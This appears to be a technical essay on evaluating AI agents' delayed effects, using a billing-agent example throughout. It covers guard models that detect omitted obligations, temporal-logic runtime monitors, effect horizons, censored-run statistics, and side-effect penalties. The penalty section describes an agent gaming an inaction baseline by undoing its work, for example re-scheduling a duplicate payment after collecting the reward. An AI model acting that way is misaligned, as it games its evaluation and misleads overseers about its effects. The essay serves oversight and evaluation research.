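The missing fields are easy to add at the time of the call, when the software already has the order number and due date. The outcome is harder to record. The researchers found a similar problem with approvals. In AgentDojo, the user sends only one message, at the start, so an approval field would always be empty. In τ-bench, where users and agents converse, 52.5% of 1,980 runs contained an approval before the agent changed anything. Similarly, a field for the event that discharges the obligation will stay empty if the benchmark stops recording as soon as the agent stops.

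### Finding obligations that nobody recorded

When the trace has no obligation entries, a model can try to infer them. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with ObligationBench. The paper uses "obligation" to mean a safety-critical action that a task required and the agent did not perform, such as deleting an unencrypted copy of customer data after using it. Most guard models, which monitor other models for safety, look for forbidden actions and can miss such omissions.

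The benchmark contains 240 records of coding agent runs. Half of the records contain 339 unfulfilled obligations in total, and the other half, from the same tasks, contain none. The researchers ran agents on four models, used GPT-5.6 Sol to propose the missing actions, and had two experienced software engineers review and correct the results. The engineers agreed on the full list of missing actions in 82.2% of cases before discussing their disagreements.

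The best of 14 existing models, Claude Opus 4.8, found 48.97% of the obligations. No existing model produced a complete and correct list of obligations for more than 10% of the records that had any. Three dedicated guard models each found at most 5.6% of the obligations.

Feng and colleagues then trained ObligationGuard, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 40,000 synthetic examples. For each example, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the obligations that should remain open and then wrote a matching record, so each record came with a correct answer. ObligationGuard found 57.52% of the obligations and gave a complete and correct list for 21.67% of the records.

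Obligations were harder to find when they arose early. Five existing models found an average of 42.82% of obligations when at most four actions came after the earliest obligation arose, and 25.48% when more than 16 did. The average was 58.33% for records with one obligation and 23.56% for those with five. If each obligation were explicitly recorded when it arose, the model would not have to search for it later, but somebody would have to recognise it at the time.

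Finding the omissions also led to safer work. The researchers had an agent attempt 186 coding tasks and gave it ObligationGuard's list when it first tried to stop. The share of tasks with working and secure solutions rose from 6.5% to 15.1%, compared with 8.1% after a general reminder to check for safety problems. Most of the gain came from fixing solutions that already worked but were unsafe, and the share of working solutions, secure or not, hardly changed.

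All the obligations in ObligationBench were already due when the run ended. The harm might come later, for instance if another program reads the leftover file, but the agent could and should have deleted the file before stopping. The billing agent's payment, by contrast, is unfinished but not late at 16:15 on Monday, and the agent has nothing left to do about it. A guard that looks only for missing actions could report that the supplier has not been paid, and an agent acting on that report might pay immediately, duplicating Thursday's transfer. The guard needs the due time and the order number so that it can ignore OB-17 on Monday and report it if it is still open after Friday.

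## Deadlines and effect horizons

OB-17 requires the company to pay the supplier by the end of Friday. Because this duty has a deadline, a monitor can reach a final verdict even if the payment never goes through.

Metric temporal logic (MTL) expresses such limits by attaching time intervals to the operators of LTL. Ho, Ouaknine and Worrell (2018), in *On the Expressiveness and Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic*, trace it to a 1990 paper by Ron Koymans. With hours as the unit, ◇[0,72] executed means that the bank executes the payment within the next 72 hours, and □[0,48] ¬returned means that the payment doesn't come back within the next 48 hours. An operator without an interval has no time limit, as in LTL. Checking these formulas requires event timestamps, which the agent benchmarks in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* don't record.

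A deadline on one operator doesn't always make the whole rule decidable. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a test that a developer can apply to the formula itself. The test concerns only "until" operators without a time limit, however deeply nested, and counts "eventually" as a form of "until". If each of these operators is inside an even number of negations, a monitor can detect every case in which the rule is satisfied. If each is inside an odd number, a monitor can detect every violation.

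The rule that the bank eventually executes every scheduled payment is equivalent to "it is not the case that, eventually, the agent schedules a payment and the bank does not eventually execute it". The first "eventually" is inside one negation and the second is inside two, so the test gives no guarantee. This is consistent with the earlier proof that no finite record can show whether such a rule was kept or broken. If the second "eventually" is limited to 72 hours, the test counts only the first, so a monitor can detect every violation.

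### When time alone settles a rule

If the bank never executes the payment or sends a message, no event marks the end of the 72 hours at 16:05 on Thursday. The alarm events of Chesani and colleagues are one way to trigger a verdict at that moment.

Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues (2025), in *Time for Timed Monitorability*, instead give their monitor the current time as well as the events so far. In one example, a rule requires event *a* within the first 10 time units and forbids event *b* during the first 20. After *a* at time 3 and an irrelevant event at time 7, the verdict is still undecided. By time 22, with no further events, it is "satisfied".

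*Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a monitor that gets the same effect by adding an empty observation at the current moment. It then evaluates each rule twice, once on the record as it stands and once with every unexpired deadline treated as met. It reports a violation only if the rule is false both times. If the results differ, the verdict is inconclusive.

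However, this monitor gives only true-or-false verdicts once the recording ends. That may suit a recording of a complete conversation, but for the billing agent it would cause the same false fail on Monday as LTLf.

A verdict that a deadline was missed is final only if the log is complete up to that deadline. If the bank executes the payment at 15:50 on Thursday, before the deadline, but doesn't report it until 17:00, a monitor that declares a violation at 16:05 is wrong. MonPoly, the monitor used to replay the agent benchmarks, requires events to arrive in order, as *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (2017) points out. An evaluator who knows that the bank's reports can be a day late should therefore wait until Friday afternoon before declaring Thursday's deadline missed.

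Careless timestamps can also shift a deadline. Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, note that a single tool call can make several facts true at once. For example, scheduling a payment may create an entry, reserve money and open an approval case. If the monitor moves its clock forward one step for each fact, the facts appear to happen one after another, which distorts every time window that contains them. The monitor gives no warning of this, so the software that records the trace has to give all facts from one call the same timestamp.

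### Calculating the formula horizon

The formula horizon is the longest time after an event that a monitor may need before it can decide a timed formula about that event. A developer can calculate it from the formula alone, starting with the innermost part:

| Formula | Horizon |
|---|---|
| A plain fact | 0 |
| Not *a* | The horizon of *a* |
| *a* and *b*, *a* or *b*, if *a* then *b* | The larger of the two horizons |
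| Eventually *a*, or always *a*, within *u* hours | *u* plus the horizon of *a* |
| *a* until *b*, within *u* hours | *u* plus the larger of the two horizons |

Ho and colleagues call this quantity "future-reach" and describe it as an overestimate. For example, the statement "the bank executes the payment within 72 hours, or it doesn't" has a horizon of 72 hours, although it is true from the start.

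Suppose the supplier's work is for one of the company's customers, who needs to know if the payment goes wrong. The company sets this rule: the bank must execute a scheduled payment within 72 hours, and if the payment comes back within 48 hours of its execution, somebody must tell the customer within 24 hours of the return. For a single payment, the formula is:

scheduled → ◇[0,72] (executed ∧ □[0,48] (returned → ◇[0,24] told))

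The calculation has four steps:

1. "Told" is a plain fact with a horizon of 0, so "told within 24 hours" has a horizon of 24.
2. "If returned, then told within 24 hours" also has a horizon of 24, the larger of 0 and 24.
3. This requirement applies throughout the 48 hours after execution, which gives 48 + 24 = 72.
4. The execution itself may take up to 72 hours, which gives 72 + 72 = 144.

The agent scheduled the payment at 16:05 on Monday, so an evaluator with a complete log can give a final verdict by 16:05 on Sunday. If the company puts "always" in front of the formula to cover future payments, the whole rule has an infinite horizon, but each payment still has a horizon of 144 hours.

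In *Robust Online Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic*, Deshmukh, Donzé and colleagues (2015) calculate in the opposite direction, from the whole formula down to its parts. Signal Temporal Logic is a relative of MTL for measurements such as speed or temperature. The method shows how long each fact's value can still matter, and therefore how long the evaluator needs each data source. In the billing example, the bank's execution reports matter until Thursday at 16:05, its return reports until Saturday at 16:05, and the company's messages to the customer until Sunday at 16:05.

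### Events that settle the rule sooner

Sunday at 16:05 is the worst case. It applies only if the bank executes the payment at the last permitted moment and the payment comes back at the last moment of the following 48 hours. Other sequences settle the rule earlier:

| What happens | Final verdict | When |
|---|---|---|
| The bank doesn't execute the payment | Violated | Thursday 16:05 |
| The bank executes it on Thursday at 09:00, and it doesn't come back | Satisfied | Saturday 09:00 |
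| It comes back on Friday at 10:00, and somebody tells the customer at 11:30 | Satisfied | Friday 11:30 |
| It comes back on Friday at 10:00, and nobody tells the customer | Violated | Saturday 10:00 |

The monitor can reach its verdict on Friday at 11:30 only because the same payment can't come back twice, a fact the formula doesn't contain. Without that fact, the monitor would have to wait until Saturday at 09:00.

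The formula horizon gives the latest time for a verdict, and Grosen and colleagues calculate the earliest. While a rule is undecided, their monitor reports the minimum wait before it could be finally satisfied and the minimum wait before it could be finally violated. For example, if a rule requires an event between times 20 and 40, then at time 5.1 these waits are 14.9 and 34.9.

If the monitor's only rule is that the bank must execute the payment within 72 hours, then at 16:15 on Monday a final violation is at least 71 hours and 50 minutes away. If the monitor also has the rule that the bank won't act before the agreed time on Thursday, a final success is at least 64 hours and 45 minutes away, so the evaluator has no reason to query the bank before 09:00 on Thursday. For a rule without a deadline, the wait for a violation is infinite, and if both waits are infinite, the evaluator can stop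 watching. Grosen and colleagues prove that a program can calculate these waits for any rule that can be expressed by a deterministic timed automaton, which has clocks and at most one possible move for each event at a given time.

### Monitors that report late

Some monitors wait until the time window ends even if an early event has already shown whether the rule was broken. *The MonPoly Monitoring Tool* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) explains that MonPoly accepts "eventually" inside a rule only with an upper time limit, and delays evaluating it until it has read the data for the whole window. If a rule forbids payments above 5,000 euros for the next 72 hours and the agent makes one after an hour, MonPoly reports it only after the 72 hours have passed, when it may be too late to stop the payment.

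The monitor in *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* reports such violations immediately. MonPoly processed several of the test rules faster, by a factor of up to 1,000. But a three-day delay matters far more than processing speed when somebody could still cancel a payment.

Early verdicts can be faster to compute than delayed ones. *MSTLO* (Thomsen, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that supports both methods. On an "until" rule with a limit of 1,000 seconds, early yes-or-no verdicts took 1.1 microseconds per reading and delayed ones took 3.7, because the early method can stop searching once the answer is clear. A third method, which also calculates how narrowly the rule could still be met or missed, took about 2,700 microseconds per reading.

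Early verdicts can also shorten testing. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped simulations of car components and student projects as soon as the result was certain, which saved 10% to 20% of the simulation time in most experiments. An evaluator who keeps a test bank and mail server running after each agent run could shut them down once every rule has a final verdict.

Developers also have to phrase the rule so that a monitor can report a missing event. Basin and colleagues use the policy that a manager must approve each published report within six days. MonPoly can't check the formula if it leaves the manager's identity open, because a missing approval has no particular manager attached, so the rule has to require approval by "some manager". Similarly, if the log records who sent each message, a rule that somebody must tell the customer has to require a message from "some sender".

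### Effects without a finite horizon

The calculation gives no last date for the nightly reminders. If the company requires every reminder to go to a customer who still owes money, that is an "always" rule without a limit, so its horizon is infinite. As with the rule about misaddressed emails, a monitor can detect a violation but never confirm success.

The webhook has a similar problem. If the company requires a correct refund within 24 hours of every dispute, the evaluator can judge each refund one day after the dispute arrives, but another dispute may always follow. Deshmukh and colleagues show that a monitor can track several common kinds of unlimited rule with a fixed amount of storage, so memory isn't the obstacle in either case.

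Thomsen and colleagues suggest replacing an infinite limit with a sufficiently large finite one. This works well for their example of an incubator, whose temperature should recover within minutes. It is harder to justify for a reminder job, which may run correctly for months and then fail when the company changes its customer database. The company has three main ways to obtain a finite period:

| Repair | Nightly reminders | Refund webhook | What stays unjudged |
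|---|---|---|---|
| An expiry date, such as 31 January | The job ends on that date | The webhook ends on that date | What happens if somebody renews it, and whether customers needed it for longer |
| A cap on firings, such as 30 reminders or 10 refunds | The job ends after about 30 nights, or later if an outage delays it | The webhook has no last date, because the tenth dispute may never come | When the remaining refunds will happen, if ever |
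| A cut-off, such as 30 days of observation | The job continues | The webhook continues | Everything after day 30 |

An expiry date or a cap changes the effect itself. With a limit of 200 euros per refund, a cap of ten refunds limits the webhook's total cost to 2,000 euros, although nobody can predict when the company will have to pay. This may be enough for an evaluator who mainly wants to limit the damage, but one who needs a verdict by a certain day needs an expiry date, and the system that runs the job has to enforce it.

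An evaluator who sets a cut-off only changes the question they are answering. After 30 correct nights, they can report that the job sent no wrong reminders within 30 days. To report that the job is safe, they have to assume that later nights will be like the first 30, and they should state this assumption next to the score.

Some cut-offs have a firmer basis. An evaluator watching for refunds of authorised direct debits, for example, can stop eight weeks after the last collection, when the payers' right to a refund ends. Grosen (2024) describes a monitor that also takes assumptions like this as input and uses them to predict outcomes. If the assumptions are wrong, its verdicts may be wrong too.

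### Choosing an effect horizon

The effect horizon is the stated period after a run during which an evaluator watches for and counts the run's effects. The evaluator chooses it, while the formula horizon follows from the rule. The effect horizon should be at least as long as the time needed for a final verdict on every rule with a deadline, plus the longest reporting delay. It may need to be longer, because a rule may not cover every effect that matters.

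Under the payment rule, for example, if the bank executes the payment on Thursday at 09:00 and nothing comes back within 48 hours, the rule is permanently satisfied on Saturday morning. But the supplier's bank may still return the money as late as the following Wednesday. The rule then doesn't require anyone to tell the customer, and the final verdict remains "satisfied". That verdict is correct for the rule as written, but the company still hasn't paid the supplier or told the customer.

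An effect horizon of 11 days would cover the return on Wednesday and the day after it, when the company should tell the customer. The company should also correct the rule. MTL measures elapsed time and doesn't account for weekends or bank holidays, so the simplest fix is to calculate the last return date from the bank's calendar and store it with the payment, as OB-17 does with its due time.

For many effects, no rule or contract sets a date. A customer may complain about a misleading email the next morning or after a month. The evaluator then has to estimate from earlier runs how long such effects take to appear, and those runs are often incomplete too.

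### Runs that nobody follows to the end

Suppose an evaluator starts with 100 runs of the billing agent and counts a run as harmful if somebody later has to correct a mistake it caused. Five runs turn out to be harmful on day 1. The evaluator then stops following 38 of the other 95. Six of the remaining 57 turn out to be harmful by day 7.

The 38 runs are right-censored, which means observation stopped before any later harm could be seen. The simplest calculation divides the 11 known cases by 100 and gives a harm rate of 11%, but it treats all 38 runs as harmless for the whole week when the evaluator watched them for only a day.

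The Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each run for as long as somebody followed it. It calculates the share of runs that stay harm-free in each period and multiplies the shares:

| Period | Runs followed | Runs with harm | Share that stays harm-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 100 | 5 | 95/100 = 0.95 |
| Days 2 to 7 | 57 | 6 | 51/57 ≈ 0.895 |

The product is 0.95 × 51/57 = 0.85, so the estimated harm rate by day 7 is 15%. The full method starts a new period each time harm appears, but it gives the same result here because nobody drops another run after day 1.

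The additional four percentage points come from the censored runs. If these 38 runs have the same risk as the 57 that the evaluator kept following, about 38 × 6/57 = 4 of them became harmful unseen, which brings the total to 15. Leaving out the 38 runs would give 11/62, or about 18%, which is too high because it ignores that all 38 got through day 1 without harm.

With so few cases, the estimate is rough. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate its uncertainty, gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.5% to 23.5%.

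Censoring also makes harm seem to appear sooner than it does. Of the 11 known cases, 5 (45%) appeared on day 1, but those 5 are only 33% of the estimated 15 cases in total. An evaluator who looks only at known cases will therefore tend to choose too short a horizon. The error is larger if many runs are recent, since a run from last Friday can't yet show a two-week delay.

The data also don't cover harm after day 7. To choose a horizon, the evaluator could follow a smaller set of runs for much longer and then choose the shortest period that includes, for example, 90% of the harm found. Even if none of 60 runs that were harm-free on day 7 shows harm by day 30, the true rate of harm in that period could still be almost 5%, at the 95% confidence level.

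### Why a run drops out

The estimate of 15% depends on the assumption that the 38 censored runs were as risky as the others. This is reasonable if the evaluator chose them at random to save money, or if they were simply the newest runs and neither the agent nor its tasks had changed. It is less reasonable in other cases:

- The evaluator may have closed the runs that looked safest. If their risk was half that of the others, about 2 of the 38 became harmful, and the true rate is 13%.
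- Customers may have stopped replying because they were unhappy. If the risk was double, about 8 became harmful, and the true rate is 19%.

Without any assumption, the evaluator can only place the rate in this group between 11%, if none of the 38 became harmful, and 49%, if all of them did. The recorded outcomes can't narrow this range because they don't include those of the 38 cases. Logging why each observation ended helps, as does following up on a random sample of the dropped runs. If the evaluator contacts the customers in 10 of the 38 cases and finds 4 that became harmful, the assumption of equal risk looks doubtful, since it predicts about one.

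Cancelled effects need different treatment. Suppose the 38 runs dropped out because a supervisor cancelled everything they had pending, and no harm was possible afterwards. The evaluator then knows the outcome of all 100 runs, and 11% is the correct rate of actual harm.

An evaluator may instead want to know how much harm the agent would have caused without the supervisor. For that question, the 38 runs are censored, and 15% is a fair estimate only if the supervisor cancelled effects regardless of their risk. A good supervisor cancels the most dangerous effects, so the agent's own rate is probably higher than 15%. Before calculating the score, the evaluator has to decide whether it should describe the agent alone or the agent with its supervisor.

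### What a longer horizon costs

A long horizon usually adds little computation. *Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic using Sequential Networks* (2019) compared monitors on ten realistic rules and traces of a million steps, and two of them, Reelay and MonPoly, took almost the same time whatever the time limits in the rules. But MonPoly slowed down on a rule designed to make it store many events. Basin and colleagues report a study at Google in which MonPoly checked 26 billion events from two years of logs, after the researchers had split the logs into parts.

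A longer effect horizon keeps more runs open at once. A company that evaluates 200 runs a day has about 1,200 open at any time with a 6-day horizon, and 6,000 with a 30-day horizon. Each open run may need a working test account and somebody to answer questions about it. With the 30-day horizon, the scores also arrive a month late, when the company may already have replaced the model.

Observing for longer also makes causes harder to identify. A customer who complains on day 2 about Tuesday's email is probably complaining about the agent's work, but by day 60, employees and other agents have sent the same customer many more messages. The evaluator may need a comparison group, such as similar customers whom the agent never contacted, to estimate how many complaints would have come anyway.

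The estimate also becomes less precise as fewer runs remain under observation. If the evaluator in the example follows only 10 runs until day 20 and one of them then shows harm, the estimate rises from 15% to 23.5%.

Evaluators can publish results for several horizons, such as 5% harm by day 1 and 15% by day 7, instead of waiting for a single late score. They have to compare agents at the same horizon. A second agent with 12% harm by day 7 would be safer over the week than the agent in this example, even though 12% is higher than the first agent's day 1 result.

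## Predicting later effects from a model of the environment

An evaluator who can simulate the bank, the mail server and the scheduler can often calculate the later effects within minutes instead of waiting out the effect horizon. The simulation must keep a list of pending items and a rule for what each one does when it comes due.

### Facts, clock and queue

The state of such a simulation has three parts: the current facts, such as the account balance, the clock, and a queue of pending events, each with a due time or a trigger. A tool call can change the facts at once, add an item to the queue or remove one. At 16:15 on Monday, the billing agent's queue contains five items:

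| Item | Due time or trigger | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder job | Tuesday 02:00 | Sends reminders and adds itself again for the next night |
| Customer email | Tuesday 08:00 | Sends the email |
| Payment | Thursday 09:00 | Takes 4,800 euros from the account |
| Refund webhook | A customer files a dispute | Issues a refund and stays in the queue |
| Report | The manager reads it | Depends on her decision |

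The run is over, so the evaluator lets the queue play out with the agent inactive:

1. Find the item with the earliest due time and move the clock to that time.
2. Remove the item and apply its effect to the facts, if the facts allow it.
3. Add any new items that result, such as the next night's reminders.
4. Repeat until the queue is empty or the clock reaches the end of the effect horizon.

The clock jumps from one item to the next, so the simulation reaches Thursday's payment in five steps.

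*Engagement Process* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar state for agents in general. The next state is drawn from a distribution *F*(· | *s*, *A*), where *s* is the present state and *A* is the set of actions the agent has just started. Because *s* can include processes still under way, it can keep changing when *A* is empty. The play-out is the case where *A* is empty at every step after the run.

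Whether simulating the environment forward gives a single result depends on what can still vary. *Natural Actions, Concurrency and Continuous Time in the Situation Calculus* (Reiter, 1996) uses a logic that represents a situation as the sequence of actions so far. An agent can perform or withhold its own actions, but natural actions, such as a falling ball hitting the floor, must happen at their predicted times unless something earlier prevents them. Natural actions needn't be physical, since a contribution to the Electronic News Journal on Reasoning about Actions and Change (1997) includes bus schedules among them. A bank's execution of a queued order also fits the definition.

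*Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, a textbook chapter that draws on Reiter's paper, states as a theorem that if all actions are natural, the world can develop in only one way. This applies to the evaluator's case if the agent is inactive, nobody else intervenes, and the simulation fixes what each effect is and when it is due.

### Two payments that are harmless separately

Suppose the company's account holds 8,000 euros, and the billing agent also schedules a payment of 4,000 euros for Friday at 09:00. A checker that compares each payment with the balance at the time of the call approves both, because no money has left the account yet. The play-out shows the problem:

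| Clock | Only the 4,800-euro payment | Only the 4,000-euro payment | Both payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 16:15 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Thursday 09:00 | 3,200 | 8,000 | 3,200 |
| Friday 09:00 | 3,200 | 4,000 | −800 |

Checking the calls in pairs can also miss an overdraft. If an account holds 8,000 euros, it can cover any two of three 3,000-euro payments, but all three overdraw it by 1,000. The play-out finds such combinations in a single pass because each item changes the balance that the next one uses.

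A large queue is easier to check if the evaluator can tell which items affect each other. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) describes a test environment in which every tool declares what it reads and writes. A tool for changing a calendar entry, for example, declares that it reads and writes the entry whose number it is given. Two calls can interact only if one of them writes something that the other reads or writes. Both payments write to the same account, so the evaluator has to simulate them together, but it can leave out an unrelated calendar change. The declarations don't include amounts or due times, so they can't replace the simulation.

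The earlier rule that the balance must cover all scheduled payments also catches the problem on Monday, since 8,000 is less than 8,800. But it raises an alarm even if a customer is certain to pay 1,000 euros on Wednesday, which would leave 200 euros in the account on Friday. The play-out avoids this false alarm if the queue includes the customer's payment, so the evaluator has to add pending events to the queue that the agent didn't create, including direct debits and jobs left by earlier runs.

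### How a play-out can end

If the agent had only queued the email and scheduled the two payments, the queue would be empty after Friday at 09:00. Nothing more could happen in the simulation, so the evaluator could treat the last event as the end of the trace and use LTLf, a logic for finite traces. When the evaluator used the same method on Monday, it failed the agent for a payment that wasn't due.

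The queue never empties because the reminder job adds its next firing each night. The evaluator can either stop at the effect horizon or look for a repetition. If the simulation contains no randomness, and the facts and the time left until each queued item are the same at 02:01 on two nights, everything between those nights will repeat forever. The evaluator can then judge the endless series from one cycle. This works only if the comparison leaves out facts that change but affect nothing, such as the total number of reminders sent.

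A play-out can also get stuck before it reaches the next day. *Time, Concurrency, and Processes* gives the example of an action that always happens halfway between the present and time 1. It happens at 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on, so an event due at time 1 never happens. Real schedulers prevent this by checking for jobs at fixed intervals, but a simulated mail server that delivers instantly can get stuck in a similar way. If two automatic replies answer each other endlessly at 08:00 on Tuesday, the clock never reaches Thursday. The evaluator should limit how many items can fire at one moment and investigate any run that hits the limit, since the agent may have created a real loop.

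**The result depends on external events.** The webhook has no due time because nobody can predict when a customer will file a dispute. The evaluator can still work out which disputes would matter. If the customer pays the 1,000 euros on Wednesday, both payments go through unless refunds before Friday at 09:00 exceed 200 euros. Reporting this condition is more useful than reporting "unknown", because the company can respond by keeping another few hundred euros in the account.

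When only a few external events are possible, the evaluator can simulate every combination. If three customers could each file one dispute this week, there are eight combinations of who files, and more if the timing matters. A rule that holds in all of them is settled within the simulation. LTL3 gives fewer final verdicts because each must hold for every logically possible continuation, including those in which the bank executes an order that nobody placed.

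When delays are unknown, a model can also allow several outcomes. *Delayed Effects of Actions* (Doherty and Gustafsson, 1998) describes a circuit in which closing a switch starts two processes. One turns on a light, and the other opens a second switch that must be closed for the light to work. If the light's delay is shorter than the second switch's, the light comes on briefly and a detector records it. If it is longer, the light never comes on. Without information about the delays, both outcomes remain possible in the logic. In the billing example, the customer's 1,000 euros may arrive before or after 09:00 on Friday, and the account is overdrawn only if they arrive after.

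### Delayed effects in logic and planning

An item in a simple queue has a fixed effect at a fixed time or after a fixed trigger. AI researchers developed several languages for less regular cases, mostly in the 1990s and early 2000s.

*Delayed Effects of Actions* (Karlsson, Gustafsson and Doherty, 1998) uses temporal action logic, in which time passes whether or not anyone acts. *Temporal Action Logics* (Doherty and Kvarnström, 2008) explains that one change in the world can trigger another, either immediately or after a specified delay. This allows the logic to describe interactions that are hard to represent with a queue of pending effects. In one example, a pedestrian presses a button, and the light turns green after a delay. Pressing the button again during the wait has no effect, but a queue that added an item for each press would produce two green phases.

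Another example from Karlsson and colleagues resembles the billing case. Bob sends his bank a bill to pay, realises that his balance is too low and makes a deposit at the last moment. The payment and the deposit reach the account at the same time. The logic adds up all changes to the balance at that moment, so Bob avoids an overdraft. A queue has to process one item first, and if it starts with the payment, it reports an overdraft. The right answer depends on how the bank orders its bookings, so the evaluator has to find out.

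Delayed rules also need a condition for interruptions. Doherty and Gustafsson first try the rule that a person who is out of a lake will be dry some minutes later. The person starts on the shore but then jumps in, so the rule requires them to be dry when they are wet. The researchers correct it by adding the condition that the person stays out of the lake the whole time. Similarly, a rule that money leaves the account three days after an order should require that nobody cancels the order in the meantime. A queue can handle an explicit cancellation by deleting the item. However, a queued payment reminder will still go to a customer who has just paid unless the developer adds a condition to the item.

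The event calculus, which Chesani and colleagues used to track commitments, can also calculate when a trigger will occur. In Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained*, someone turns on a tap at time 5, and the water rises by one unit per unit of time. The vessel is 10 units high, so it overflows at time 15. This time is calculated from the water level, so nobody has to enter it as a due time. The same method applies to a server that an agent has forgotten, if the provider shuts it down once the bill reaches 500 euros. At 5 euros an hour, the shutdown comes after 100 hours, but starting a second identical server after 40 hours brings it forward to hour 70. A queue item still set for hour 100 would be 30 hours late.

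Shanahan also describes reasoning backwards, from a result to the events that would explain it, whereas a play-out runs only forwards. An evaluator who finds the account overdrawn on Friday could reason this way to search for possible causes.

Planning languages describe a problem for a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions. Edelkamp and Hoffmann's *PDDL2.2* added timed initial literals, which are facts that become true or false at known times whatever the planner does. For example, a bank's payment system may become available at 08:00 and unavailable at 18:00. Hoffmann and Edelkamp's *The Deterministic Part of IPC-4* lists the other addition as derived predicates, which are facts that follow from other facts by a rule, as "overdrawn" follows from a negative balance.

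Timed initial literals express less than the queue does, because no action can add or cancel them. But they let the planner search for a way around the coming events, while the play-out only shows what happens if nobody does anything. The planner could find, for example, that moving the 4,000-euro payment to the following Monday avoids the overdraft.

PDDL+ extends these languages with processes, which change a quantity while a condition holds, and events, which happen as soon as their conditions are met. The server's rising bill is a process, and the shutdown is an event. A planner could use this description to decide when the company has to delete the server.

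Reiter's logic, the situation calculus, is useful for comparing interventions because it represents all possible histories as branches, including one in which a supervisor cancels the payment on Tuesday and one in which nobody does. In Reiter's example, a ball must bounce when it reaches the floor, but someone may catch it first. Similarly, the supervisor is free to cancel, but the bank must execute any order still in place on Thursday.

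### Comparing the run with inaction

A play-out includes events that would have happened without the agent. If the company's rent is due on Wednesday, the balance falls whether or not the agent ran. To isolate the agent's contribution, the evaluator can run a second play-out in which the agent never acts, starting from the state at 16:00 on Monday, and compare the two.

This comparison comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Researchers wanted to penalise side effects that the reward doesn't mention, such as a robot breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2019), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how many options an action has removed. Let *R*(*s*, *x*) be a number from 0 to 1 that shows how quickly the agent could get from state *s* to state *x*, with 0 meaning that it never could.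 The penalty is the average over all states *x* of:

max(0, *R*(baseline, *x*) − *R*(current, *x*))

The agent receives a large penalty for breaking a vase, because it can no longer reach any state in which the vase is intact. The penalty for moving the vase to another table is small, because the agent can move it back.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is also penalised for changes that others caused. An inaction baseline avoids this by using the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing since the start. A stepwise baseline uses the state that would exist if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing instead of its latest one.

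The stepwise comparison misses delayed effects. When the agent schedules the 4,000-euro payment, the balance is 8,000 euros whether or not it makes the call. The agent could still cancel the payment, so it has lost almost no options. On Friday at 09:00, the agent is inactive in both branches, and the payment is in both because it was already queued one step earlier. The comparison again shows no difference, so the payment is never counted as an effect of the agent's action.

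Inaction rollouts repair this by playing out both branches from the moment of the call:

| Clock | Agent schedules the 4,000-euro payment | Agent does nothing instead | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, directly after the call | 8,000 | 8,000 | 0 |
| Thursday 09:00 | 3,200 | 3,200 | 0 |
| Friday 09:00 | −800 | 3,200 | 4,000 |

The method now attributes the overdraft to the call that scheduled the 4,000 euros, but only because that call came second. If the agent had made it first, the method would attribute the overdraft to the 4,800-euro payment. An evaluator who scores the whole run can avoid this dependence on order by comparing the run with one in which the agent did nothing from 16:00 onward. That comparison attributes the overdraft to the two calls together.

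Inaction baselines can cause a problem if developers use the comparison as a training penalty. If the baseline assumes the agent did nothing from the start of the run, the agent may learn to undo its own good work. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. Since the vase would have broken without the agent, an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back after collecting the reward. A billing agent could similarly cancel a duplicate payment, collect the reward and schedule the duplicate again.

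A stepwise baseline removes this incentive, but it also removes the incentive to correct mistakes. Suppose the agent finds at 16:08 that the payment it scheduled at 16:05 has the wrong recipient. The payment is now part of the baseline, so the agent incurs no penalty for leaving it alone. If the penalty counts every difference between the two branches, it penalises cancelling, because cancelling changes what happens on Thursday. Relative reachability counts only lost options, so it may not penalise the cancellation, but it doesn't reward it either.

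Doing nothing can also be harmful partway through a task. An agent may cancel an incorrect order so it can submit a corrected one. If it stops between the two steps, the supplier won't be paid. That outcome counts as normal under a stepwise baseline, so the agent isn't penalized for failing to submit the new order.

These problems arise when the agent can adapt to the penalty. An evaluator who only wants to describe a finished run can use inaction rollouts without creating such incentives, as long as nobody trains the agent on the results. The evaluator should still use complete inaction as the baseline, because a stepwise baseline would hide the agent's failure to correct its mistake.

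### Errors in the model of outside systems and people

Every prediction from a play-out depends on how accurately the simulation represents the outside world. Even the predicted overdraft of 800 euros assumes that the bank allows overdrafts. If the bank refuses the 4,000-euro payment instead, the account keeps its 3,200 euros and the recipient isn't paid. The play-out gives a precise answer under either assumption, but it doesn't show which one is true of the company's bank.

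Tool descriptions often lack the details needed to predict later effects. For example, the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers label a tool as read-only or destructive. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census by Trofimov and Novikov of 98,291 registered tools, which found that such labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does. If a payment tool is labeled "destructive", the evaluator still doesn't know when the money leaves or what happens if the account is empty.

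Leaving a delay out of a simulated environment can greatly change an agent's results. Li and colleagues used a toy task with a deadline, in which an agent chose one of five levels of reasoning before it acted. Higher levels were more accurate but slower. The researchers trained one agent in an environment where reasoning took time and another where it was instantaneous, then tested both where it took time. The agent trained with instantaneous reasoning chose the slowest level in 93.6% of episodes, missed the deadline in 79.0% and succeeded in 16.1%. The other agent never missed the deadline and succeeded in 46.7%. An evaluator whose simulated bank executes every order instantly could similarly pass an agent that schedules its payments too late.

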